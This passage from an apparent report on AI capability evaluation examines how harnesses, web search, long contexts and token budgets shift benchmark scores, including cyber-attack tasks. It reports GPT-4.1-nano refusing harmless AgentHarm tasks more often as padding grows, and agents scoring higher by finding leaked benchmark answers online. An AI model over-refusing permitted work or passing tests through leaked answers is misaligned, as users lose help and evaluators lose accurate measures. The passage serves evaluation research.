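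The helper agents caused by far the largest fall, but this result rests on very few successes. It comes from Agents' Last Exam, where the lead agent completed only about 5% of 63 tasks, or roughly three, so losing one would be a fall of a third. An overview figure in the same paper gives larger drops for what appears to be the same effect (12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for helpers). Both problems make the exact size of the change less believable than its direction.

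Ke and colleagues looked at the office tasks that the lead agent had solved with a few helpers but then failed with many. The main problem was that the agent had stopped calling some of the helpers that had made the earlier attempt succeed. Calling new, irrelevant helpers was a less common problem.

Adding skills had little effect because the GPT-5 agents opened almost none of them. In a version of the test that offered only relevant skills, an agent based on the newer GPT-5.5 used 82% of them. The unchanged 18.9% in the table therefore doesn't show that the skills were useless. The retrained gpt-oss also did not use its browser on most hacking attempts. An evaluator who adds a tool and finds no improvement needs to check whether the model used it.

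A developer can undo these losses by restoring the earlier harness, but customers usually can't choose which version of a product they use. An assistant that passed a firm's test in March may fail the same task in June, even though its developer has only added features.

Some harnesses also change by themselves. Ke and colleagues tested methods that keep the weights fixed but save notes on past attempts or rewrite parts of the harness after practice. A memory of earlier tool use raised the share of office tasks completed with the full set of tools from 30.2% to 38.6%. A method that rewrites the harness's own code raised the result with helper agents from 8.8% to 18.5%. Most of these methods gave no benefit on Agents' Last Exam, but the gains on office work are large enough to matter for an upper-bound claim. This is because a system with such a memory may pass a threshold weeks after the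 test without anyone deciding to change it.

### Why some effects are large and others small

The quality of the weaker harness probably explains more of the variation than anything else. GPT-4 Turbo's large gain on buffer overflows was measured against a harness that suited the task badly. METR's default harnesses were probably good already, which would explain why Claude Code and Codex had no advantage over them. The three harnesses on Terminal-Bench Pro are established products that developers use for this kind of work. A study that compares competent harnesses can estimate how much an evaluator loses by picking the second best, but not how much someone would gain by replacing a poor one.

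The task limits how much any harness can add. A model can't do long exact calculations reliably without a computer, so the code tool supplied something the model lacked on Tong and colleagues' problems. On the atmospheric science problems, the best models could already do nearly everything in words. On tasks in between, such as the harder GAIA questions, the model has the necessary skills but has to organise many steps, so the way the harness arranges the work can make a difference.

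Small samples blur the picture. Suppose that two harnesses attempt the same *n* tasks, that *b* tasks are solved only in the first and *c* only in the second. The difference between the scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is about

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With 50 tasks, *b* = 6 and *c* = 2, the difference is 8 points and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 19. With 500 tasks and the same proportions, the interval runs from about 5 to 11. A 50-task experiment therefore can't distinguish a harness that makes no difference from one that adds 15 points, so the small gaps on Terminal-Bench Pro are weak evidence that harnesses hardly affect the score.

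Chance can also exaggerate an effect. Starace's gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of three scores, so it will almost always be above zero even if the harnesses are equally good. The 28-point gap is also the largest of ten such gaps. An evaluator should expect a gap closer to the typical one in the table, though the largest is a better guide to what could go wrong.

Limits on time and tokens can hide a harness's strengths. A harness that makes the agent test its work or try a second approach may need more than the 15 minutes allowed. MiniMax M2.5 hit the time limit on 10 of its 50 tasks in OpenCode. If it had solved half of those with more time, OpenCode's lead over Goose would have been about 10 points larger, unless Goose had also gained from the extra time. In the poem experiment, the harness had its effect because the agent still had ratings left to use.

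Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models and the leading products to measure a model's best performance. Tailoring the harness to each model would make a comparison unfair, because one model's harness might have received more work. By this reasoning, the developer of Alder could use one plain harness to rank it against Birch. To support the claim that Alder cannot reach 40%, the developer would need the strongest harness it can find or build, and preferably several, since the best harness for another model may not suit Alder.

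## Web search: added knowledge and answers found online

A search tool can change what a test measures as well as the score. Without web access, a question about a rare drug tests what the model learned in training and how well it reasons from that. If the model can look the drug up, the question also tests whether it can find a good source and recognise a bad one. A model that knows little medicine may then do better than one that knows a lot but trusts the wrong page.

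Search can raise a score because the model finds useful information, such as the drug's official label, and works out the answer from it. The model may also find the test question posted online with its answer, which researchers call search-time contamination. Unlike training data contamination, this can happen even if the model has never encountered the question before. A hospital that relies on the score needs to know which happened, because its assistant will still be able to look up drug labels but won't find posted answers to questions about new patients.

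### Three levels of leakage

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens to deep research agents, which search the web over many steps before answering. They distinguish three levels:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include an address that points to the benchmark or to a site that often hosts test material. The agent has not yet opened the page.
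- **Question context:** the agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question, or the passage behind it, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer:** the agent opens a page that contains both the question and the correct answer.

Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent that provides a full record of its searches. It answered 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. One benchmark, HLE-149, is a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in dozens of subjects.

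The researchers detected metadata by matching web addresses, and question context by measuring how much of the question's text appeared on the page. They used another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to detect explicit answers, which required a long word-for-word match with the question and the right answer beside it. The table gives the share of questions affected at each level, and a question can count at more than one level.

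| Benchmark | Metadata | Question context | Explicit answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 32% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 30% | 2.9% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 74% | 14.3% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 41% | under 0.1% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE-149 | 48% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 32% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

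The metadata figures probably overstate the problem. The rules flagged every address on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and addresses containing words such as "question" or "test", so they could flag a page about a blood test. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with a flagged address than on the rest.

Explicit answers had a much clearer effect. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time at the step where it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. Steps with no provisional answer counted as wrong, which exaggerates the increase somewhat.

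### How much the leaks raised the scores

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. That figure matches the gap on HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions without a suspicious web address. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, so those answers can't have added more than about 2 points. The rest of the gap may be there because some questions were harder than others. On MedMCQA, the agent scored about 3 points lower overall than on the questions without a suspicious address, although nearly a quarter of the answers had leaked.

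A better estimate of the leaks' effect excludes the leaked questions the agent would have got right anyway. On MedMCQA, it answered 481 of the 507 leaked questions correctly. If these were as easy for it as the other questions, it would have got about 72.5% of them, or 367, right without search. The leaks would then have added about 114 correct answers, or 5 of the 15 points gained. The true share could be higher, because an agent may search longer on hard questions and so be more likely to find a leak.

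On MedXpertQA, by contrast, the agent correctly answered only 17 leaked questions in a set of 2,450, so the leaks the researchers detected explain less than one of the 12 points gained.

A high rate of contamination doesn't always have a large effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Its score without search was already so high that the leaks could add little. A third agent, Step Deep Research, had a leakage rate of 9% on the same questions.

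The commercial agent Valyu had no leaks on these 100 questions, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, instead of the open web. The researchers then tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles. An appendix reports contamination in 65 of them, while the main text gives 78%. Either figure shows that an agent with no leaks on one benchmark can still be badly contaminated on another.

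### Finding answers or confirming guesses

Even if the answers haven't leaked, a high score on a search test may not mean that a model searches well. The model may remember a likely answer and use the web only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) checks whether models do this on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions meant to require long searches.

The researchers first tested six models without tools on a version of BrowseComp that has a fixed library of documents. The models still answered 26.1% of the questions on average, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, and MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5%. The researchers then let the models search the library, but removed every document that supported the correct answer. The average fell to 6.2%, so the models did far worse when they searched a library without the supporting documents than when they had no tools.

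The search records suggest a reason. More than half of the queries used information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, the models used it less than a third of the time.

The fall to 6.2% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instructions also changed. Without tools, models were told to commit to their best guess, while the standard search prompt instructed them to investigate rigorously and answer once they had enough information. That may have made them less likely to give a correct guess that they couldn't confirm. Starting a search from a guess also isn't necessarily a bad method, since human researchers do it too.

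The second half of the paper avoids this problem by introducing 335 new questions whose answers the models are unlikely to know. Each depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark. People solved 31% of the new questions they tried and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, so the answers in the two sets seem about equally hard to find by searching.

Without tools, all the models scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Individual models' scores fell by 14 to 36 points in the paper's results table, though its abstract gives 25 to 40. Rankings also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 was last of the seven open models on BrowseComp but second on the new questions.

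These agents can therefore find answers they didn't already know, but BrowseComp scores overstate how well they do this. Memory may not explain the whole gap. BrowseComp has been public since 2025, and some of its answers are online, so leaks could also have raised the older scores.

### The same model with and without tools

Companies often publish two scores for Humanity's Last Exam, one with tools and one without. In the table, the figures for the two Opus models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and those for the other three models come from a comparison by the trade publication R&D World (2026).

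| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |

Each pair of scores comes from one model, so differences in training can't explain the gains. But Opus 5's tools included code execution as well as search and a way to open web pages, so we can't credit all 8.4 points to the web. Code can help a lot on some tests. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Opus 5 went from 29.6% to 83.0% when Anthropic gave it code execution and a tool for cropping images. The result for Tongyi Deep Research comes closer to isolating the effect of search, because Wang and colleagues turned off only the web search. That agent gained 9.4 points on HLE-149 with search, though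 it is a much weaker model and the questions cover only two subjects.

The token budget may differ too. Anthropic capped both Opus 5 runs at one million tokens and didn't use compaction. For Mythos Preview, the run with tools used compaction and up to three million tokens, according to an online summary also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Some of its 7.9-point gain may come from the longer runs. Comparing figures from different sources is also risky because people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions, which are generally higher, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*.

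The difference between the two scores could understate how much search helps, because Opus 5 may have seen some of the questions in training. The exam came out in January 2025, and the model has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. If it memorised some answers, it could give them without tools, and search would not improve its score on those questions.

The ranking of the models also depends on the tools. Mythos 5 scores 2.7 points higher than Opus 5 without tools and 0.2 points lower with them. A 0.2-point gap is too small to establish that Opus 5 is better, but Mythos 5's lead without tools is no reason for a customer who will always use search to pay more for it.

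### Countermeasures and how they fail

**Blocking websites.** For the exam with tools, Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, both in search results and when the model tried to open a page. For BrowseComp, it blocked all of Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, and any page containing the word "browsecomp". According to PKM Wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of a post by Anthropic, the company's most effective measure was blocking search results that name the benchmark.

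Blocking pages that name the benchmark misses copies that leave the name out. Medical exam questions circulate on flashcard and homework sites, and in one of Wang and colleagues' examples the agent found its answer on Chegg, a study-help site. Blocking can also remove information the agent should use. An evaluator could stop the leaks on PubMedQA by blocking PubMed, but would then be testing a medical agent that can't look up medical research.

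Reviewing logs can catch leaked answers on sites that nobody thought to block. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read all the Opus 5 transcripts for the exam with tools, and counted confirmed leaks as wrong answers. This kind of review requires a full log, but many commercial agents provide only a summary and a list of web addresses.

Reviews also miss some leaks. Wang and colleagues' automatic detector found 83% of the leaks that people had identified in a sample of Medbullets questions, although the sample contained at most a dozen leaks. Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, lowering the score on the exam with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%, after an improved review found three more cases.

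Counting every flagged answer as wrong can lower the score too much, because the model might have succeeded without the leak. When Anthropic re-ran 11 flagged BrowseComp problems with the leaked material blocked, Opus 4.6 still solved eight. Re-running flagged problems takes more work but gives a fairer score.

**Keeping the questions private** stops search engines from returning them, but running the test may put them online. PKM Wiki reports that some commercial websites turned earlier agents' search queries into permanent page addresses, which later agents could find. Private questions are also harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

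New questions about recent facts protect against both memorized and leaked answers, but only for a while. The LiveBrowseComp questions went up on Hugging Face in May 2026. Opus 5, released two months later, has a May 2026 knowledge cutoff, so its training data may already include some of the facts that were supposed to be new. Replacing the questions takes a lot of human work, and scores on the old and new sets aren't directly comparable.

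**Using a closed collection.** Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same isolated collection of documents. If the collection contains no copies of the test, this keeps agents from finding the answers and makes comparisons fairer. But a model that searches a tidy collection well may still do badly on the open web, which has advertisements, outdated pages and contradictory claims.

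### Splitting up a 15-point gain

Suppose that a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without search and 55 with it. The logs show that it read six of its newly correct answers from a leaked copy of the benchmark. With *G* and *L* again standing for the questions gained and lost,

*G* − *L* = 15

and the number of new correct answers without a known leak is

*G* − 6 = 9 + *L*

At least nine are therefore still unexplained, or 13 if misleading pages made the model miss four questions it used to get right.

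The evaluator can't assume that useful information explains all nine. Some could come from leaks the reviewer missed, a code tool added at the same time, or a larger token budget. Chance could also play a part, and the evaluator can't judge how much from the two scores alone. Suppose that, leaving out the six leaked questions, the model gained nine correct answers and lost none. By the formula for two harnesses in the previous section, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 4 to 16 points. If it gained 19 and lost 10, the net result is the same, but the interval runs from about −1 to 21, so the improvement could be due to chance alone.

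The corrected score is between 49%, if the model needed the leaked answers to all six questions, and 55%, if it needed none of them. The evaluator can narrow this range by blocking the leaked copy and rerunning the six questions. If the model solves four of them, the corrected score is 53%.

For a hacking test like Alder's, the developer should check what the model found online before discarding an answer. A posted solution to a practice exercise does not help against a new target. But if the page describes a flaw that many real systems still have, an attacker could find the page just as easily, and the success should count towards the 40% threshold.

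## Experiments with longer contexts and larger token budgets

"Longer context" can refer to four different changes:

- The model accepts more text at once, for example one million tokens instead of 200,000.
- The model's input actually contains that much text. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, and Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, tested this by giving agents more text to deal with while keeping the instructions the same.
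- The model may read and write more tokens in total on one task. UK AISI tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.
- The harness uses compaction, so a run can go on after the window fills up. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, compared agents with and without it.

Raising the context limit doesn't affect a run that stays below the old limit, as long as the weights are the same. If Alder never uses more than 50,000 tokens on a hacking task, its score of 20% still holds after the developer raises the limit from 200,000 to a million.

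A developer may train a model further to handle longer inputs, which can damage its existing abilities. The experiments in this section can't show whether this training lowers scores on short tasks, because they give short and long inputs to the same weights. To find out, a developer would have to run the same short tests before and after the extra training.

### What happens when the window fills

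Hadeliya and colleagues used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools, such as a search engine, to carry out harmful tasks or harmless equivalents. They chose the easiest versions of the tasks, which name the first tool to use and list the steps, so that the length of the input would be the main obstacle. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, and 800,000 in one case. The table shows the results with random tokens placed after the task.

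| Model | Permitted window | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | rose from about 5% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and to zero at 200,000 | fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | fell by 10 points at 200,000 tokens | fell slightly, then rose near the limit |
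| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stable up to 10,000 tokens, with no longer tests | very high throughout |

The paper's summary reports drops of more than 50% at 100,000 tokens in models with context windows of one or two million tokens. Grok 4 Fast shows this more clearly than GPT-4.1-nano, whose score on harmless tasks did not halve until 200,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 held up best, but its listed window is shorter than 200,000 tokens, so it may not have received all the padding.

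With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate was about 10% according to the abstract, but it is described as having halved in the results section, which would leave it at about 40%. The model's score on the harmful tasks also fell sharply, so it seems to have become less able to do anything, which makes either fall in refusals less alarming. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose, but the rise is hard to interpret as caution, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

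The kind of padding also affected performance. GPT-4.1-nano did best with passages of fiction, followed by Wikipedia articles on the task's subject, then random tokens, and did worst with descriptions of other tasks. Performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. This order is closer to ordinary use, where the latest request comes at the end of a long conversation, so the table may overstate the decline most users would experience.

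#### Newer models with more to read

LOCA-bench tests newer models in a more realistic way. Zeng and colleagues took 15 office tasks and increased the amount of data surrounding each one. In one task, an agent has to find all of a student's final exams on a course website and in emails, then list them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the number of courses and messages grows. Each model attempted five versions of every task at each length, or 75 attempts per length. The lengths in the table measure how much information an agent would need to read.

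| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

All the models did worse at longer contexts, so the problem is not limited to the older or smaller models that Hadeliya and colleagues tested. The ranking also changed. Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.2 by 24 points at the shortest length but trailed it at the two longest. At 256,000 tokens it was behind by only five attempts out of 75, which could be chance, but its large lead had clearly disappeared.

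The records suggest how the agents failed. One agent, which had to search a shop's catalogue of more than 200 products, stopped after it fetched the first 100 and found no match. Another correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46.

These results don't isolate the effect of length. A student with more courses has more exams to record, so the agent has more chances to make a mistake. The harness also discarded the oldest text when a run exceeded Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, so some of the drop at the longest setting could come from missing information.

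*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) comes closer to isolating length. It tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming in cases where they could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance still fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the input stayed well within the models' advertised context windows. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question. Asking the model to repeat the evidence before solving the problem helped, because it turned a long task into a short one.

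If Alder scored 20% with short prompts, its developer can't promise 20% to a customer who pastes in a year of emails first, since the longer prompt may lower the score. But a lower score with the emails does little to support an upper bound on Alder's capability, because an attacker can leave them out.

### Hundreds of worked examples in a prompt

A long context window can also make a model better at a task by leaving room for solved examples. If each example takes 2,000 tokens, a million-token window can hold about 500 of them before the new problem. The model can learn the pattern from these examples without any change to its weights. The effect resembles fine-tuning, but it lasts only while the examples are in the context.

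Long context windows made it possible to put hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt, a method called many-shot prompting (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*). In the best-known early study, by Agarwal and colleagues (2024), accuracy often improved as the number of examples grew, especially on tasks with a fixed structure, according to a summary by Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*).

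Upasani and colleagues followed this up with two Llama models. In one test, the models sorted customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. The 8-billion-parameter model kept improving until it had about 50 to 70 examples of each category, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total. Changing the order of the examples changed its accuracy by 2–3%. The 70-billion-parameter model did better with fewer examples, but its accuracy fell when it was given the largest number.

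Translation improved only slightly with more examples. On graduate-level science questions, the larger model improved with up to four examples of step-by-step reasoning, then levelled off and got worse with more. Upasani and colleagues suggest that long examples compete for the model's attention. Many-shot prompting seems most useful when a task has rules or categories that the model has to learn, and less useful when the model already gives the right kind of answer without examples.

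More examples can also lower performance in other tests. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of science quiz questions correctly with 256 examples but 73% with 512. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) compared examples in the prompt with fine-tuning. Three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but performance dropped sharply when the prompt contained more than 900. Fine-tuning continued to help as the data grew. These models are fairly small, and leading models may make better use of long prompts.

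An evaluator who wants the best score should therefore try several numbers of examples instead of filling the window. Many-shot prompting would weaken any ban on outsiders fine-tuning Alder, because anyone with access to a million-token window could still show the model hundreds of solved hacking tasks. Such a prompt might not count as "reasonable" under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, because it could supply some of the skill. But if it takes Alder past 40%, the model is dangerous whether or not the prompt counts as reasonable.

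### Keeping the context short

A long task doesn't have to produce a long context. The harness can save a long document as a file and let the model open parts of it, and it can compact the record of earlier steps. Belcak and colleagues tested both methods on 13 benchmarks, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared agents that kept their whole history with agents that kept their contexts short, commonly below 16,000 to 50,000 tokens.

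Short contexts reportedly reduce accuracy little or not at all. On long software tasks, performance did not collapse even when the model could take only one action before the harness compacted the context. With three open-weight models, generating a token in a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as in a 16,000-token one, so developers have a reason to add compaction to a product after testing it.

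*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) seems to show the opposite. Nine models, mostly small or fairly old, performed sequences of up to 32 operations, such as updating account balances. Success fell as the sequences got longer, and it fell faster when Mittal shortened the history given to the model. When all the operations arrived in a single message, success fell at about the same rate as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

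That conclusion is too broad for contexts of 100,000 tokens, since 32 short operations would not normally come close to filling a modern window. The experiment does show that shortening a history can remove something the model needs. The result may differ from Belcak and colleagues' because of where the work is stored. An agent repairing a program saves its changes to disk and can reread them, but in Mittal's tasks, a balance missing from the shortened history may be impossible to recover.

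LOCA-bench also tested compaction, on the tasks with 128,000 tokens of information. It made little difference, but the test was weak for two of the three models. Compaction began at 200,000 tokens for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while their ordinary runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, so it probably never started in many runs. For DeepSeek-V3.2, compaction began at 100,000 tokens. The model's runs became nearly eight times as long, but it completed only two more of the 75 attempts.

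Another way to keep the context short worked better. Zeng and colleagues let the models write programs that called the tools, processed the output and returned only the final result.

| Model | Original harness | With compaction | With programs that call the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 36.0% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3% | 24.0% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 24.0% |
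| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.0% | not tested | 40.0% |

Opus 4.5 reached 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of this method but only 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent harness. In that harness, it launched many helper agents, sometimes without the tools they needed, and filled its context with useless material.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) used helpers more successfully, by dividing a long input among them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 76% on inputs of up to four million tokens, twice the context window of Grok 4 Fast. Each length had only 14 to 16 questions, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, a low score with a full context window may reflect how one harness handles long inputs and be a poor guide to what the model could do in another.

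### UK AISI's budget study

In June 2026 UK AISI published a study of how models perform with far more tokens than usual. The main experiment tested three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Data from two of the institute's cybersecurity tests brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

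The researchers used one simple harness and made three changes to the usual procedure:

1. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt in the main experiment, and 50 or 100 million in the cybersecurity tests.
2. The harness compacted the context when it passed 130,000 tokens.
3. The model could submit up to 999 answers. A separate model ended the attempt if at least three answers in a row meant the same thing.

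In the main experiment, each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it reported only that the answer had been saved. An attempt earned full credit if any of its answers was correct. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, an attempt received the score of its best answer.

The table compares the score at the largest budget that published tests typically use with the score at the study's own limit.

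| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Expanded budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
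| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The error ranges on the two large gains are almost as big as the gains themselves, so the averages are a poor guide to any one model. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because it is based on only 12 tasks. Each task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain amounts to solving about 1.4 more tasks. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

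The study may slightly overstate the gain on Humanity's Last Exam because its baseline is stricter than the usual test. Published tests allow the model up to 64,000 tokens of output, whereas the study's limit counts everything the model reads and writes.

The gains on programming are small because the starting budget was already large. TerminalBench normally sets a time limit, which the researchers converted to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens, and the table starts from the upper end of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the work, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. The two figures are compatible if most of the improvement on TerminalBench comes before 7.3 million tokens, in which case an evaluator who stopped at one million would have missed it.

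HealthBench scores barely improved with more tokens, even though the starting budget was very small. A model can run a program to test a fix, but it has no comparable way to check medical advice. AISI suggests that this is why extra tokens help more with code, mathematics and hacking. It also lists other possible explanations, such as an unsuitable harness or a judge that cannot recognise better answers.

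### What the model does with the tokens

Models also did better when they could submit more answers. Between the first answer and the last useful one, the share of successful attempts rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the model whether each answer was right significantly increased the gain on two benchmarks, from 9 points to 25 on Humanity's Last Exam and from 13 to 16 on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers found no significant effect of this feedback on the other three.

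Those gains may not carry over to a product if its users can't recognise a correct answer. A programmer can test five proposed repairs and keep the one that passes, but a patient given five diagnoses may have no way to choose between them. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

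Many attempts ended long before the tokens ran out. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98% stopped because the model kept giving the same answer, and only 2% used the whole budget. The model's failure to generate new ideas limited its score in that harness. A prompt to try different approaches might have raised the score further, as one did in the experiment with poems.

The researchers also estimated the effect of dividing a model's token budget among ten separate attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance that at least one succeeded was 61%, compared with 42% for one long attempt. On FrontierMath, the average rose by only 3 points, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt.

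The method that does better with a small token budget can do worse with a larger one. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) reports a small experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, generating several answers and choosing one solved 80% of the tasks, while an agent that tested and revised its work solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the first method solved 78% and the agent solved 93%.

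Time limits can have the same effect as token limits. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write training tasks that have to be neither too easy nor too hard for another model. When the researchers gave an agent based on Kimi K3 three hours instead of 45 minutes, its score on 24 tasks rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The extra time let it try its drafts on the other model and adjust their difficulty, which it could not have done by reasoning alone. The two runs also differed in other ways, so the extra time may not account for the whole increase.

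The scoring rule can hide or exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks and can award marks for partial progress. GPT-5.5 earned about 49.5% of those marks with 37,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.2% with 225,000. Extra tokens mostly brought more partial progress, which may be useless to someone who needs the job finished. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take a person more than about two and a quarter hours.

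### Why a fixed budget can hide progress

METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the same pattern in older models generally, which lost track of their progress and failed to recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 have made much better use of long runs.

A fixed token limit therefore lowers the newer model's score more. Suppose an old model solves 20% of its tasks with 2 million tokens and 22% with 50 million, while its successor solves 25% and 45%. A test that stops at 2 million tokens would show 5 percentage points of progress instead of 23.

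The June study found this kind of difference on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off earlier, while later models generally kept improving. The newer models solved harder tasks and usually solved them more consistently. But on four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, they also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, which reduces how much a low token limit lowers their scores.

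A low token limit also affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. With a limit of 2.5 million, it may run out partway through a day-long task.

A small token budget can hide a model's cybersecurity capabilities. In AISI's March 2026 experiment, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

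#### Cyber time horizons at two budgets

AISI also calculates models' 80% time horizons. This is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the leading models, AISI estimates an increase from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

The rate of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every eight months at the lower budget, it would double every five months at the higher one.

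The 14-hour figure is uncertain, partly because it is an extrapolation. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI relied on experts' estimates for most of the set instead of timing people. According to the same post, success rates without the lower token limit were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons. The later estimates depend on the assumptions of a statistical method that adjusts for runs cut off by the limit.

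The two-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with the earlier post, in which Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time with 2.5 million tokens. A fitted horizon can still be shorter than the longest tasks a model solves if the model fails some of the easier ones. The direction of the change is well supported, since both posts and the June study found that more tokens raise success on hacking tasks, but the sevenfold increase is much less certain.

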